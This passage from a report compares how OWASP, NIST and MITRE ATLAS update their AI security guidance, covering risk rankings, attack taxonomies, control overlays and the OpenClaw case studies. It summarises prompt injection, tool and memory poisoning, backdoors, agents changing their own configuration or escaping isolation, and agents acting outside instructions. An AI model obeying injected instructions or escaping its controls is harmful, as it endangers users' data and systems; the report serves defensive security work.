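Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, supported by both votes and incidents. Companies had moved from chatbots to agents, so a manipulated model could do more damage. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, thinks OWASP's emphasis on this risk is mistaken. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security flaws, and that restricting it would leave organisations less secure. His argument applies to systems that can repair themselves reliably, but an email assistant that only summarises messages gains nothing from permission to send them.

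Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, from tenth to sixth. OWASP now stresses cost, since an attacker can send one cheap request that sets off long reasoning, repeated tool calls and a large bill for the victim. Limiting the number of requests does not prevent this, so OWASP also calls for spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents caught in loops. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes this rise to the vote, and misinformation's rise in the ranking to the incident data.

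The vote and the incident count differed most on misinformation. Voters ranked it near the bottom, while the incident count put it near the top, and it ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a flaw and files an urgent report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. That example involves no attacker, which may be why security specialists ranked the risk low.

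Improper output handling means passing a model's output to a browser, database or other program without checking it. It fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened the entry to include cases such as chat windows that automatically load links in a model's answer. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. A company that set its budget by rank could easily make the mistake of no longer checking output.

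OWASP also renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure". The entry now covers anything an application gives the model without showing the user, including tool descriptions and policy text fetched from a database. SC Media, in an article it produced in partnership with OWASP, repeats the advice to assume outsiders can discover this material and to keep passwords out of it.

The new edition also put instructions hidden in images and audio under prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the project thought narrow new categories would fragment the list. A reader still using the 2025 edition in July 2026 therefore had the right ten headings in the wrong order, with an incomplete account of the attacks they cover.

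### Prompt injection and its missing incidents

Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

A low count is suspect for other reasons too. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the best-known public catalogue of software flaws, lists faults in particular products. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the OWASP team, said in 2023 that the catalogue would have to change to cover attacks written in ordinary language. A database may also record an injection that ends in stolen data as a data leak. Incident data contain only attacks that someone has noticed and written up. Invicti describes injection through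 images, audio and video as mostly undefended, but if criminals are only beginning to use it, there will be few records of it.

The defence effect is hard to disprove, however. If a high incident count is evidence that a risk is serious, and a low count is evidence that people are defending against a serious risk, no count could move prompt injection down the list. The explanation also fits poorly with Wilson's view that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. In that case successful attacks should be increasing, unless companies are preventing the damage by limiting what the model can access.

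Votes have a different weakness because they favor risks that already get attention. Prompt injection is the oldest and best-known attack on language models, and several of the project's sponsors sell protection against it. Security teams that already spend money on a problem have reason to consider it important. Mend.io's article suggests that practitioners are used to thinking about attackers and so underestimate failures that don't involve one. That would explain why they ranked misinformation low, but its high incident count may partly reflect the choice of sources. A database of AI harms probably collects false answers more readily than break-ins, and without it misinformation might have ranked lower by incident count.

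OWASP could test the defence effect by counting attempted injections as well as successful ones, or by comparing organisations with strong and weak defences. Deliberate attacks already provide some evidence. The 2025 finding that attackers with ten attempts succeeded about half the time suggests that the weakness persists, whatever the databases contain. That justifies ranking prompt injection high, but not necessarily above excessive agency, since an agent's permissions determine how much harm a successful injection can do.

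The project's main advice depends little on the answer. The project tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that the previous edition still left some hope that a model could resist being fooled. Like the rule of two, the new advice should stay useful longer than a list of known injection tricks.

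### Publications between editions

During the long gap, OWASP covered newer subjects in other documents. The largest was a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates to 9 December 2025, nearly eight months before the next LLM list. The agentic list ranks risks such as attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of tools and poisoned memory. OWASP released it with a practical guide to securing agentic applications, an application for security exercises and a map of security products that it planned to update quarterly.

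A second list let OWASP address agents without revising the first. In the 2026 edition, OWASP explicitly separated the scopes of the two lists. The LLM list covers a model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts through tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. Many products fit both descriptions. Excessive agency is a problem of models that act, yet it is third on the LLM list, and OWASP advises readers to use both documents. A small company now has twenty ranked risks to consider, in two lists published on separate schedules.

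The project also publishes round-ups of recent exploits. OWASP says the first for 2026 covers 1 January to 11 April, so an incident from the start of that period was 100 days old by the end. Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026* reports that the editors linked every incident to both Top 10 lists. The incidents included attacks on Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and GrafanaGhost, in which indirect prompt injection made it possible to extract data through the AI features of the monitoring software Grafana.

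Like MITRE's case studies, round-ups can appear quickly because the editors use existing names and nobody has to vote. They give readers recent examples and give OWASP material for the next ranking. But if a company follows only the Top 10 because a customer's questionnaire or an auditor refers to it, it will not see the new material until the next edition. OWASP has a separate project, the AI Exchange, for text that editors can change at any time.

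### Volunteers and sponsors

All of this work depends on people with other jobs. Wilson, for example, now works for the security company Exabeam. OWASP (2026) counted more than 30,000 members by September 2026, but these are LinkedIn followers. The project credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the new edition. Volunteers bring current experience from many companies, but the project cannot order them to meet a deadline.

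The OWASP Foundation supports the project but has limited resources, so in November 2024 the project began to accept sponsors. The first eleven included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk, HiddenLayer and Lakera, all of which sell security products or services. OWASP offered sponsors recognition as leaders in the field and insight into industry trends, and said the money would help it keep its guidance open and neutral. Four more companies, including F5 and WitnessAI, joined in September 2026.

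This creates a conflict of interest, because ranking a risk highly helps to sell protection against it. For example, the agent-security company Zenity backs the project. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 edition, Zenity's co-founder, Michael Bargury, praised the evidence for excessive agency and said it "tells enterprises where to start". The incident data support that view, and nothing in the published results shows that a sponsor bought a position. But incident data carry only a quarter of the weight, so they are a modest check on voters who share a commercial interest.

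Sponsorship can also end when a sponsor is acquired. AI Era's *OWASP* reports that larger security companies had acquired five former sponsors by early 2026, including Lakera and Prompt Security, both from the first group. A new owner may continue the support or decide it already pays for enough memberships.

### Renumbering and the crosswalks

OWASP numbers the risks by rank, so a risk's label changes whenever its rank does. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023 and excessive agency in 2025, and since August 2026 it has meant unbounded consumption. Eight of the ten labels changed meaning in the latest edition. Suppose a company reported in 2025 that its chatbot had passed testing for LLM06. A customer reading the report a year later might think the company had capped spending, when the testers had examined the chatbot's permissions.

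Respan, which sells a testing tool, warns that the change breaks links in test suites, security questionnaires and lists of controls. OWASP includes the year in each label, as in LLM06:2025, so confusion arises mainly when people omit it. Respan advises testers to record the edition with every finding. This prevents misreading, but someone still has to update the links. The 2023 entry on insecure plugin design also has no single replacement, because OWASP split it between two other entries. The Common Weakness Enumeration avoids the problem by giving every weakness a permanent number that implies no rank.

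OWASP describes its lists as awareness documents, and neither Top 10 is a compliance framework. Respan observes that auditors and corporate buyers still treat them as a baseline, so reordering a list creates work for companies even when their risks haven't changed.

Because a risk's number can change between editions, the project publishes crosswalks, tables that match the entries in one framework to those in another. In the 2025 edition, each risk had its own links to other frameworks. For 2026, OWASP replaced these with a single appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS, the Common Weakness Enumeration, two NIST documents, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and OWASP's own agentic list. A company that organises its controls by one of those frameworks can use the appendix to find the matching OWASP risk.

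The appendix lists the exact version of every framework it refers to, so an auditor can work out what a mapping meant when OWASP made it. But the mappings go out of date as the other publishers revise their frameworks. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so the ATLAS column may need correction long before the next Top 10.

OWASP has published other crosswalks separately from the edition. One maps the agentic list to the quarterly standard AIUC-1 and back. The broader GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk, which OWASP (2026) dates to 1 September 2026, connects the project's guidance with established security, risk and compliance frameworks. OWASP can correct these documents without revising the ranking, as long as volunteers check the links whenever another publisher issues a new version.

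## NIST's yearly editions, early drafts and control overlays

Unlike OWASP, which relies on volunteers and votes, NIST has paid staff and a formal comment procedure, but its publications have also come later than planned. It replaces its taxonomy of attacks with a new edition from time to time. For safeguards, it keeps a long-standing catalogue of controls and writes supplements for AI systems. All of this guidance is voluntary, and NIST often releases drafts a year or more before the final text.

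### The attack taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. It sorts them by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It also describes countermeasures and the limits of the common ones, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

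NIST released the first final edition, which has 2023 in its number, on 4 January 2024 and the second on 24 March 2025. Vassilev, Oprea and two colleagues wrote the first edition. The American and British government institutes for AI safety and security each added an author for the second.

Most of the changes concerned generative AI. NIST restructured that part of the report to reflect recent developments and the ways businesses were using the technology. In a presentation, Vassilev lists agents, supply-chain attacks, benchmark datasets (standard tests for vulnerabilities) and the main classes of prompt injection among the updates. In the new edition, indirect prompt injection gets about four pages. Supply-chain attacks get about two, covering poisoned data, poisoned models and countermeasures, and agents get less than one. The short section on agents was defensible in March 2025, when companies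 were only beginning to use them, but it gave people securing agents a year later little guidance.

NIST also added an index that gives every attack a number. Indirect prompt injection, for example, is NISTAML.015. Vassilev says the index is meant to let other documents cite a specific attack, let companies build products that check compliance, and let NIST later offer the taxonomy in a form that software can query. He also expects it to help universities plan courses.

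NIST's numbers don't imply a rank, so they avoid the problem with OWASP's labels. NIST groups attacks by the attacker's goal: making a system unavailable, corrupting its results, extracting private information or misusing it. Supply-chain attacks have their own group. Indirect prompt injection has the same number in three of these groups, but model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. If a tester writes only "model poisoning" in a report, the reader can't tell which of the three the tester means.

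Keeping such a document current requires a lot of reading. Vassilev reported in a presentation that a search of arXiv, where most researchers in the field post their papers, found more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024, or roughly 260 a month. At this rate, about 3,800 papers appeared between the two editions, more than 600 for each of the second edition's six authors. At ten minutes a paper, each author would have spent over 100 hours deciding what mattered before starting to write.

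This estimate is rough because a keyword search also finds irrelevant papers, and authors do not need to read every variation on a known attack. The monthly average probably understates the recent rate, though, because it includes the years before ChatGPT, when fewer papers appeared. The 2025 edition has about 45 pages of references after some 60 pages of text, which suggests that much of the work is choosing which papers to include.

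### The 2026 edition and its new name

When NIST released the 2025 edition, it said it planned to update the taxonomy every year, but the intervals have been longer. The first two editions came out nearly 15 months apart, and no final 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published an initial public draft, 19 and a half months after the previous edition, and asked for comments by 18 December. NIST did not explain the delay in its announcement.

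Five of the six people who wrote the 2025 edition also wrote the new draft, Hamin and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and countermeasures against them, the part the previous edition covered least, and has a separate index of those attacks. NIST took ten months to turn the March 2023 draft of the first edition into the final version. If it takes as long again, the new edition will be final in about September 2027, more than 29 months after the last one.

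How soon NIST's final text covers a new attack can depend heavily on when an edition comes out. NIST's editorial board approved the 2025 edition on 20 March, and the agency released it on 24 March. Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning on 1 April, so the next edition is the first that could include it. A reader who relies only on final texts will have waited more than 20 months, while the first named entry in ATLAS took ten. Indirect prompt injection was in a final edition 11 months after disclosure, because researchers described it shortly before NIST published the 2023 draft.

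The new edition also has a new number, SP 2400-102, and new vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, an executive order instructed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST has applied the order to its current projects but not to older publications. The guidance still covers the same kind of system. The new term is awkward in a taxonomy meant to give the field a common language, because researchers, companies and NIST's own earlier editions all use "AI". Someone who searches NIST's site for "AI" may miss the latest draft.

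Between editions, NIST posts corrections as dated notes on the report's web page. On 1 April 2025, the day of the tool-poisoning demonstration, Vassilev and colleagues had a corrected file online. It updated the authors' affiliations to reflect company takeovers and renamed institutes, and improved the text descriptions of figures. On 3 June, NIST noted an error on page x, where the index begins, and said it would correct it in a future revision. The next draft came 17 months later, and until then anyone building a product on the index had to find the note and apply the correction themselves.

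NIST used neither note to add an attack. Its reluctance helps auditors, who can be sure that two people citing the 2025 edition mean the same text. However, NIST (2026) used a mathematical proof by Vassilev to argue for continuously monitoring and updating AI defences, and NIST's taxonomy has no comparable procedure.

### Overlays on an existing catalogue

NIST's main catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, covers information systems of every kind, and federal agencies and many other organisations already have staff and procedures for applying it. NIST decided to build on this catalogue with control overlays, each of which selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can change a control's wording, add advice for a particular application, or fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

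This arrangement separates lasting text from text that goes out of date, as the proposal for school teaching standards does. NIST can leave a control unchanged and revise only the advice on what it means for an AI model. Organisations also avoid learning a whole new framework, and NIST says they can use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify rather than generate content. It describes three steps:

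1. Match the attacks in the 2025 taxonomy to controls in the catalogue.
2. Identify the controls that an organisation should already have, because they belong to the catalogue's standard set for systems of moderate impact.
3. Adapt the controls to the use in question.

The control AC-06 is an example of what the steps produce. In the catalogue, it requires least privilege for users and for programs acting for them. The outline links it to model poisoning (NISTAML.011) and data poisoning (NISTAML.013) in the taxonomy, since an attacker who cannot write to the model or the training data will find it harder to corrupt either. The control is already in the moderate set, so NIST assumes that the organisation applies it to its ordinary systems. NIST also marks it as relevant throughout the model's life.

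NIST then leaves the requirement unchanged but advises organisations to consider giving separate identities to the process that trains a model, the service that runs it and the program that monitors it. Each identity should have access only to particular datasets, model files and computers. If a criminal takes over the monitoring program, for example, its account should not be able to alter the training data. NIST also says that people and programs will need different permissions at different stages, so the organisation has to review those permissions as the model moves from training to use.

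Vulnerability scanning, control RA-05, is the only one of the 11 worked examples in which NIST also fills in a value. The catalogue leaves each organisation to decide how often to scan. In the outline, NIST proposes scanning when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or the process that feeds it, and otherwise at intervals based on the organisation's risk assessment. Tying the control to changes in the model is a good way to keep it current, because a company that replaces its model every month will scan every month without needing a new edition. An auditor still has to decide what counts as a significant change, and the organisation still decides how often to scan when nothing significant has changed.

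None of the 11 examples changes what a control requires. Six are outside the moderate set, so an organisation would have to add them to what it already does. NIST lists nearly 50 more candidates, from penetration testing to differential privacy, a technique that makes it hard to learn about any one person from a dataset. This supports the view that familiar controls cover much of what is needed, at least for predictive AI. But a small company without the moderate set would have to implement it first, and NIST asked reviewers whether it was reasonable to assume that organisations already have it.

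Some of the advice will not carry over to generative AI. For one control against malicious code, NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for SQL injection. That can work for the outline's first example, a system that predicts machine failures from sensor data, because sensor readings have a fixed format. It is much less reliable for a language model, which has to accept ordinary prose. The outline's other example, a system that screens job applicants' CVs, falls between the two.

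### Status of the overlays

The overlays for generative AI and agents come later in NIST's plan. In early December 2026, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still showed the January outline as the latest draft. NIST had renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October to comply with the executive order.

| Overlay | Planned report | Latest public text in December 2026 |
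|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | IR 8605A | Annotated outline, January 2026 |
| Generative AI | IR 8605B | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| AI developers | IR 8605C | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| Single agents | IR 8605D | Concept paper, August 2025 |
| Multiple agents | IR 8605D | Concept paper, August 2025 |

A further report, IR 8605, will explain the method for the whole series, and the January outline covers part of it.

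NIST has already missed two targets. In 2025 it aimed to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2025, and to hold a workshop by the end of December. The workshop took place on 14 January 2026, with only the outline to discuss. The federal government shutdown of October and November 2025 may have contributed to the delay. The outline set a new target of April to June 2026 for drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A, and that period has also passed.

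NIST mentions limits on its resources only briefly. It expects to finish the whole series in 2027, "pending available resources", and attaches a similar condition to matching the catalogue with its guidance for AI developers. These conditions show that the agency was unsure it would have enough people or money, but it does not blame a shortage of either for a missed date.

The order of work is a bigger problem for most readers than the delay to any one volume. Predictive AI is a sensible place to test the method because it is older and better understood. But the agent overlays come last, and agents are changing fastest and are what companies have the least experience with. OWASP, for comparison, published its list of agent risks in December 2025.

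Waiting for the 2026 edition of the taxonomy should make the agent overlay considerably better, because the overlays take their attacks from the taxonomy and the 2025 edition has less than a page on the security of agents. But this dependence also makes delays add up, since NIST must finish the taxonomy, match its attacks to controls and then put the overlay out for comment. The outline cites attack numbers from the 2025 edition, so NIST will also have to check every link against the new one.

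### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework describes the results a security programme should achieve, such as detecting an intrusion. The Cyber AI Profile sets priorities among those results for organisations that use AI or face attackers who do. It gives managers a place to start and is broader than the overlays, which will explain to technical staff how to apply individual controls.

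According to ExecutiveGov, NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and met with interested groups through the middle of the year. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft in December. NIST planned to follow it with an initial public draft in 2026. After the comment period, NIST held three online working sessions in April and May 2026 on the profile's structure, technical content and ease of use.

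NIST had not published an initial public draft by mid-November. The project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" nine and a half months after the comment period closed. The preliminary draft still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title.

The number of people involved may be part of the reason. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that more than 6,500 contributors took part through the project's community of interest, workshops and drafts. Anyone can apply to join that community, so the figure probably includes many people who only received emails. Even if only one in twenty sent comments, NIST would have had more than 300 submissions to read and reconcile.

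### Publishing before the text is final

NIST's early publications differ in how much they settle:

- **Concept paper:** a plan for the work, on which NIST asks whether it would be useful.
- **Discussion draft or annotated outline:** the proposed structure, with a few worked examples.
- **Preliminary draft:** a longer text that shows the planned direction and content. In the case of the Cyber AI Profile, NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that comments will inform the later initial public draft.
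- **Initial public draft:** a full version for formal comment.

NIST began a pilot project for "zero drafts" in 2025. Its staff collect suggestions, write a first version of a standard and offer it to a standards body, whose members can change or reject it. Starting with a usable text can save a committee months of early drafting, but it does not shorten the formal approval stages.

A request for information comes earlier still, before NIST has proposed any guidance. Its request on the security of AI agents closed in March 2026. In response, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, warned about backdoors, the hidden triggers that an attacker can plant in a model (FDD, 2026). Federal agencies process large numbers of public submissions and contractors' documents, and any of these could carry the trigger. NIST's taxonomy already listed backdoor poisoning,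 but the comment showed where an agency using agents would be exposed to it.

It is hard to trace what NIST did with the answers. The taxonomy draft of November 2026 concentrates on agents, but neither its announcement nor the project page for the overlays mentions the request. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents where agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. That document is mainly for organisations that build or test advanced agents, so a company that only uses one still has no agent overlay.

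NIST's work on AI incidents followed a similar route. More than 400 people attended a workshop on 14 May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop report on 2 November, five and a half months later. The report summarizes participants' views and lists an update of NIST's general incident response guidelines as future work.

The table shows how long each project has taken from its first public text, counting unfinished work up to 5 December 2026.

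| Project | First public text | Final text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy, first final edition | Draft, 30 October 2019 | 4 January 2024 | 50 months |
| Taxonomy, 2026 edition | Draft, 9 November 2026 | None yet | Under 1 month |
| Cyber AI Profile | Concept paper, February 2025 | None yet | 22 months |
| Control overlays | Concept paper, 14 August 2025 | None yet | Nearly 16 months |

The 50 months in the first row include more than three years in which the only public version was a draft that NIST never finalized. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was that original draft, and four of its five authors worked at MITRE. Comments closed in January 2020. In March 2023, NIST declared the draft obsolete and replaced it with a new one by different authors, which became final ten months later.

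### Using a draft

Early drafts let readers prepare before a text is final and let outsiders find mistakes while they are still easy to correct. Within a day of the Cyber AI Profile draft's release, Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told SiliconANGLE that it had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs others. Companies were already building such systems, and NIST had time to respond before its next draft.

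The overlay outline also has an omission for reviewers to catch. It links a control against denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system, to NISTAML.031, the taxonomy's number for model extraction (copying a model by querying it many times). The link may be deliberate, since both attacks can involve floods of queries. But the outline does not also cite NISTAML.014 there, the number for attacks that use up a system's energy or time. A company that had already built its compliance software on the outline would have copied the omission.

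NIST also runs a Slack channel for the overlays, where participants can comment and talk to the authors directly. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced it together with the concept paper. The channel gives the authors faster feedback than a comment period does, but it helps outside readers less because a company can't cite a chat message to an auditor as NIST's advice.

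Organisations, or the people judging them, may wrongly treat a draft as settled. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's note to clients, says the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs use to judge whether a company took enough care. Trout and colleagues likewise expect American courts to prefer free government frameworks. Neither source reports a court relying on one of these drafts, so the legal risk is still a prediction.

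The longer a draft goes without a final version, the more plausible it is that readers will treat it as finished guidance. A company that wants federal advice on AI security in December 2026 can choose between a preliminary profile from a year earlier, an outline for predictive AI, and a taxonomy in either a 20-month-old version or a draft out for comment. Many companies will reasonably use the drafts. These are labeled as subject to change, but a busy reader may notice only NIST's name.

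A security team risks little by borrowing an attack's name from a draft, or by giving its training process a separate account because the January outline suggests it. Using drafts in contracts and audits is riskier, because it turns provisional wording into an obligation. A contract that requires compliance with "the NIST AI profile", without a date or version, could hold a supplier to the preliminary draft today and to a different text after NIST publishes the next one.

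## MITRE ATLAS and the move to monthly releases

MITRE can add an entry to ATLAS without preparing a new edition, but for years it published additions at irregular intervals. In May 2026 it announced that it had moved to monthly releases.

### What ATLAS records

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as sending the data out through an agent's own tools. Some techniques have sub-techniques for their variants. A mitigation is a countermeasure, such as requiring a person to approve an agent's actions, and MITRE links each one to the techniques it works against. A case study describes a whole attack step by step. MITRE classes it as either an incident or an exercise, which is usually a demonstration by researchers.

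Outsiders can propose any of these. MITRE's *ATLAS Data* (2021), a description of the repository behind the website, explains part of the process that follows. The site checks each uploaded case study against a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a case study must contain. Programs combine MITRE's source files into one data file, which automated tests check for errors and the website uses for its content. MITRE's release notes also carry an approval number for public release, so each update needs internal clearance.

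The automated checks can catch a missing date, but MITRE's staff have to decide whether a proposed technique duplicates an existing one or deserves its own entry.

### Releases since 2021

MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with a catalogue of 30 techniques and 13 case studies. By October 2025, MITRE had listed 18 updates.

| Year | Months with an update | Number |
|---|---|---|
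| 2021, from June | June, July, October | 3 |
| 2022 | March, July, October | 3 |
| 2023 | January, February, April, October | 4 |
| 2024 | January, March, October | 3 |
| 2025, to October | March, April, August, September, October | 5 |

The longest gap between releases was seven months, from March to October 2024. The average was about three months, but an attack disclosed at a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. The expected wait for the next release is the sum of the squared gaps divided by twice the sum of the gaps, or 216 / (2 × 52), which is about 2.1 months. Evenly spaced releases would have cut the wait to 1.5 months, and monthly releases cut it to about two weeks.

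The new schedule therefore saves roughly a month and a half on average. This is useful but small compared with the ten months it took for tool poisoning to be named in ATLAS. Frequent releases can also contain very little. In October 2021, for example, MITRE (2021) added two case studies and no techniques.

MITRE seems to have started releasing ATLAS updates more often before it announced a monthly schedule. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security company Vectra AI, mentions version 5.1.0 in November 2025 and version 5.4.0 in February 2026. The numbering leaves room for two releases in between, and ATLAS has entries dated late December and late January. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) announced the schedule on 6 May 2026 and presented it as one result of Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense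 runs with member companies.

MITRE now names ATLAS releases by month. Version 2026.05 (MITRE, 2026) has a modification date of 27 May, and the July version contains new entries dated 30 June, 21 July and 31 July. These dates show that MITRE kept to the monthly schedule through July, but not whether it has done so since.

| Entries | June 2021 | September 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
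| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Techniques | 30 | 66 | 84 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 17 | 46 | 56 | 77 |
| Mitigations | – | 26 | 32 | 37 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | 42 | At least 55 |

The number of techniques in ATLAS grew by half in the ten months after September 2025, and the number of mitigations grew almost as fast. But the number of mitigations is a poor measure of how much help readers get. For example, in July 2026 MITRE added AI red-teaming as a mitigation and linked it to more than 20 techniques and sub-techniques, but red-teaming finds weaknesses that the organisation still has to fix by other means.

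### The maturity label

In September 2025, MITRE began to label each technique with the strength of the evidence behind it:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that it works in an academic or research setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Such a label lets editors list a laboratory attack early and change one word later. Without it, they must either list the attack beside those that criminals already use, which makes it look equally urgent, or wait for a victim. "AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning", the November 2025 entry on poisoning the data that agents' tools retrieve, was still rated Feasible in July 2026. MITRE rated the destruction of data through an agent's tools as Demonstrated in February 2026 and as Realized by July.

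The website's maturity filter lets readers choose among these levels. A team deciding what to monitor this week might reasonably look only at Realized techniques, but one designing a product for next year should include the other levels because they give early warning. For example, Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning five months before the Postmark theft.

The label records the best available evidence, but not how often an attack happens or how much damage it does. The definition of Realized also doesn't require the attack to succeed. MITRE records an incident from July 2025 in which someone slipped instructions to wipe users' files into Amazon's coding assistant, but a syntax error stopped the code from running. The label hasn't removed the editorial delay either. Tool poisoning would already have qualified as Demonstrated when MITRE introduced the levels, but ATLAS didn't name poisoned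 tools until four months later.

### The OpenClaw report

MITRE's quickest case studies are about OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers and connect to their messaging accounts. Its sudden popularity in January 2026 gave MITRE a chance to try a quicker kind of publication.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 January | A researcher reports hundreds of control panels open to the internet, some of them exposing credentials |
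| 26 January | The same researcher shows that a malicious add-on can run commands on users' machines |
| 1 February | The security company DepthFirst shows that one click on a malicious link can give an attacker control of the computer |
| 3 February | HiddenLayer shows that a web page can plant lasting instructions in the assistant |
| 6 February | MITRE enters all four as case studies in ATLAS |
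| 9 February | MITRE publishes its report |

MITRE's report (2026) came 15 days after the first event and six days after the last. Its analysts broke each attack into ATLAS techniques and drew a graph of the steps. Prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to the agent's configuration recurred. The analysts concluded that the worst attacks on such software may exploit trust, settings and autonomy more than low-level programming errors. Restricting what an agent can change about itself would therefore interrupt several attacks.

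The accompanying announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), describes the recurring steps as chokepoints that adversaries rely on. This is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because the graph is based on four attacks, all of which ATLAS classes as exercises. It reflects what a few researchers chose to try within ten days, and criminals may prefer other methods.

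MITRE also counts "seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't identify them, and in the next sentence it says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. Its table includes several that ATLAS already listed, such as poisoning an agent's memory. "New" may mean new to MITRE's analysis of this product. Readers can't tell from the report what had changed in the catalogue.

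The mitigations column contains only "Still Under Investigation" for three techniques: clicking a malicious link, changing the agent's configuration and escaping the isolated environment in which the agent runs. These make up most of the 1 February attack, so ATLAS gave readers a clear account of that attack but almost no countermeasures. Publishing with this gap was still better than holding back the other advice for weeks. By the end of July, MITRE had linked at least one mitigation, red-teaming, to changes in an agent's configuration.

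Working quickly also made the report somewhat less clear. It mentions more than 4,000 downloads of the malicious add-on within an hour, while the ATLAS case study records 16 users who downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. The larger number seems to come from a download counter that the researcher had inflated to make the add-on look trustworthy. The report mentions the flaw that made this possible, but a hurried reader could easily mistake 4,000 for the number of people affected. MITRE has since edited two of the four case studies, one in April and one in July.

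MITRE called the investigation the first in a series, and Cunningham and Dotter describe it as a model for future rapid responses. OpenClaw's community also uses ATLAS. Its *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* groups threats to the software by ATLAS category and invites readers to report new ones.

### ATT&CK and its two releases a year

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers behave in computer systems of all kinds. The ATT&CK *Version History* shows main releases every April and October from October 2023 to April 2026, and MITRE published the next on 13 October 2026. Smaller releases in between correct typos and data but seldom add content. *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026), for example, labels its entries as patches.

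The slower schedule suits a catalogue that already covers most of its subject. ATT&CK's section on company networks, its largest, had 706 techniques and sub-techniques in October 2026, nine more than in April. ATLAS had 178 in July, 38 more than the previous November. Not counting replacements, ATLAS grew by nearly five entries a month and the ATT&CK section by fewer than two. If ATLAS were released every six months, each release would add almost 30 entries, and the average wait for a release would be three months.

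ATT&CK users get more notice in return. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. It had explained its reasons in a post in March and published transition advice with the release. A company that had sorted hundreds of alerts under the old tactic could plan when to re-sort them.

The July ATLAS file still had the undivided Defense Evasion tactic, three months and several releases after ATT&CK split it. Monthly releases keep a document aligned with the catalogues it borrows from only if someone also checks those catalogues monthly. ATLAS and ATT&CK also overlap more as attackers adopt AI. The October release of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI and an account of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, so a security team may need both catalogues to describe one attack.

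### Identifiers and version numbers

People who build detection tools write rules that raise an alert when a program or user does something suspicious. They tag each rule with the number of the technique it detects, so that an analyst can look up the technique behind an alert and a manager can see which techniques the company covers.

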